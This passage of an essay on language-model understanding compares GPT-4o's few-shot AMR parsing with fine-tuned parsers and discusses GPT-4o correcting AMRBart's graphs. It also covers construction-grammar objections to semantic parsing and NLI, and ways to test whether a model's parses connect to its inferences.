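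Li and Fowlie tested GPT-4o on the full AMR 3.0 test set, with five examples chosen for their similarity to each sentence. Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026) compare its score with those of fine-tuned models in *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*:

| Model | How it learned AMR | Smatch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | five examples in the prompt | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.80 |
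| Flan-T5 | fine-tuning | 0.83 |
| AMRBart | fine-tuning | 0.84 |

The Llama model comes from *Enhancing AMR Parsing with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues (2025). The model has only a billion parameters and is much weaker in general than GPT-4o, yet it scored 20 points higher.

Yuen and colleagues had more success using a language model to correct another parser's output. AMRBart parses a sentence and then turns its graph back into English. GPT-4o compares the new sentence with the original, lists the differences in meaning and edits the graph. In one case, AMRBart's graph showed a teacher leaving, and GPT-4o changed it so that the student left.

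When the prompt included some extra grammatical information, the corrections raised AMRBart's Smatch score on GrAPES sentences from 0.800 to 0.822. SemBLEU, which also compares longer chains of connected nodes, rose from 0.671 to 0.706. On the ordinary AMR 3.0 test, Smatch rose only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.845.

GPT-4o worked better in this role than GPT-5.2 and o3, which made too many unnecessary edits. This doesn't show that the newer models interpret sentences less well, because an edit can count as unnecessary for departing from AMR's conventions, and Yuen and colleagues warn that the prompt needs adapting to each model. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2.

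### Misunderstanding or unfamiliar notation

A model that writes a bad graph may have misunderstood the sentence, or it may not know how to express its interpretation in AMR. Li and Fowlie found evidence of the second problem when they scored GPT-4o on GrAPES categories:

| Category | GPT-4o | AMRBart |
|---|---|---|
| Words not seen in AMR training | 61 | 45 |
| Difficult Wikipedia links | 33 | 9 |
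| Words like "baker" that need several nodes | 14 | 84 |
| Commands like "Go!" | 4 | 66 |

GPT-4o beat AMRBart where general knowledge of words and names helps, and did worst where AMR has special rules. It scored 4% on commands. As a chat model that follows instructions, it evidently recognises a command, so the low score must come largely from gaps in its knowledge of AMR's rule for commands, which is to mark them with "mode imperative" and add "you" as the one who acts.

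The success of the small Llama model supports the same conclusion, although fine-tuning isn't a perfect control. It teaches a model the notation, but it may also teach the model to interpret sentences it would otherwise have misread. Examples in a prompt are less likely to do this, but five examples can't cover all of AMR's conventions.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested the models without the notation, asking them to describe each sentence's events, participants and modifiers in plain English. GPT-4 identified all the participants in the main event 60% of the time, compared with 50% in its graphs, and often made similar errors in both formats. For "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", it wrongly found two separate events both times. They concluded that the models might have a more basic difficulty with analysing meaning.

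Ettinger and colleagues' questions still required grammatical analysis, however, and many fluent speakers couldn't list the modifiers of an argument either. The researchers distinguish knowing about language from using it well. "What was the house like when he woke?" would better test whether a model had understood the sentence. For the baker's sentence, a tester could ask who had the spyglass. A model that answers correctly but draws the wrong edge probably needs help with AMR. If it answers that the moon had the spyglass, its problem goes beyond the notation.

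GPT-4o's corrections to AMRBart's graphs are some of the best evidence that it understands more than its own graphs show. It spotted that a graph had the wrong person leaving, even though it would probably have written a worse graph from scratch. But it had AMRBart's English version to compare with the original, which made the mistake much easier to find.

### The objection that language doesn't follow rules

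In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) object to both semantic parsing and NLI as tests of understanding. They argue that people interpret sentences using a vast number of learned constructions, rather than by applying general rules to words with fixed meanings. A construction is a pattern that pairs a form with a meaning and adapts to context. For example, "ago" normally follows a period of time, so listeners understand "three rest stops ago" as a time.

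Semantic parsing misses much of this, in their view. A formula could use the same predicate for "The girl loves mosquitoes" and "Mosquitoes love the girl", although the two kinds of love have little in common. A rule that treats a green cube as something that is both green and a cube fails for green tea, which is closer to yellow. NLI has a similar problem. When someone says "The boy is depressed; The boy is not depressed", listeners look for a sensible interpretation, such as that he is sad but not clinically depressed. If the correct label is "contradiction", a model that interprets the sentences this way would be marked wrong.

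These examples are good reasons not to treat every departure from a reference as a misunderstanding. But a formal representation doesn't have to give each word one meaning. An annotator can make "green tea" a single concept and use different senses of "love" for girls and mosquitoes. The two statements about the boy could become:

sad(boy) ∧ ¬clinically_depressed(boy)

This formula is consistent and shows how the listener resolved the apparent contradiction, which a label of "neutral" would not show. The example is therefore a stronger objection to NLI than to semantic parsing, provided the parsing test accepts more than one reasonable reading.

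Defenders of formal tests can also point to sentences whose meaning has little flexibility. A model that takes "The judge was paid by the actor" to mean that the judge paid the actor has misread it. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions behave like rules, but consider them a limiting case. They also point out that speakers' choice between "Jane gave the cake to John" and "Jane gave John the cake" depends on context and on the verb. But a listener who hears either sentence still knows who received the cake.

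### Whether a model uses its own parse

A correct parse doesn't show that a model uses that interpretation when it draws inferences. Often the parser is a different system from the one whose errors need explaining. If a chat model gets an NLI pair wrong, AMRBart's graph of the premise is no evidence of how the chat model processed it.

The two can also differ within a single model. In the syllogism experiments, Qwen3 4B translated most arguments well enough for a theorem prover but misjudged the validity of about a fifth of them when it had to work from its own formulas. When Li and Fowlie had GPT models explain a graph step by step, the explanations did not always match the partial graphs. They add that such an explanation may be unrelated to how a model builds a graph without explaining it.

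To test whether a model's parses and inferences are connected, a researcher could ask it for each in separate conversations and focus on the sentences it misparses. If the model attaches the spyglass to the moon and also accepts "The moon had a spyglass", the two errors probably have a common source. If it draws the same wrong graph but rejects that hypothesis, the graph doesn't show how the model interpreted the sentence when it answered. A correct parse and a correct inference are weaker evidence of a connection, because the model could have learned to draw the graph and answer the question from separate examples.
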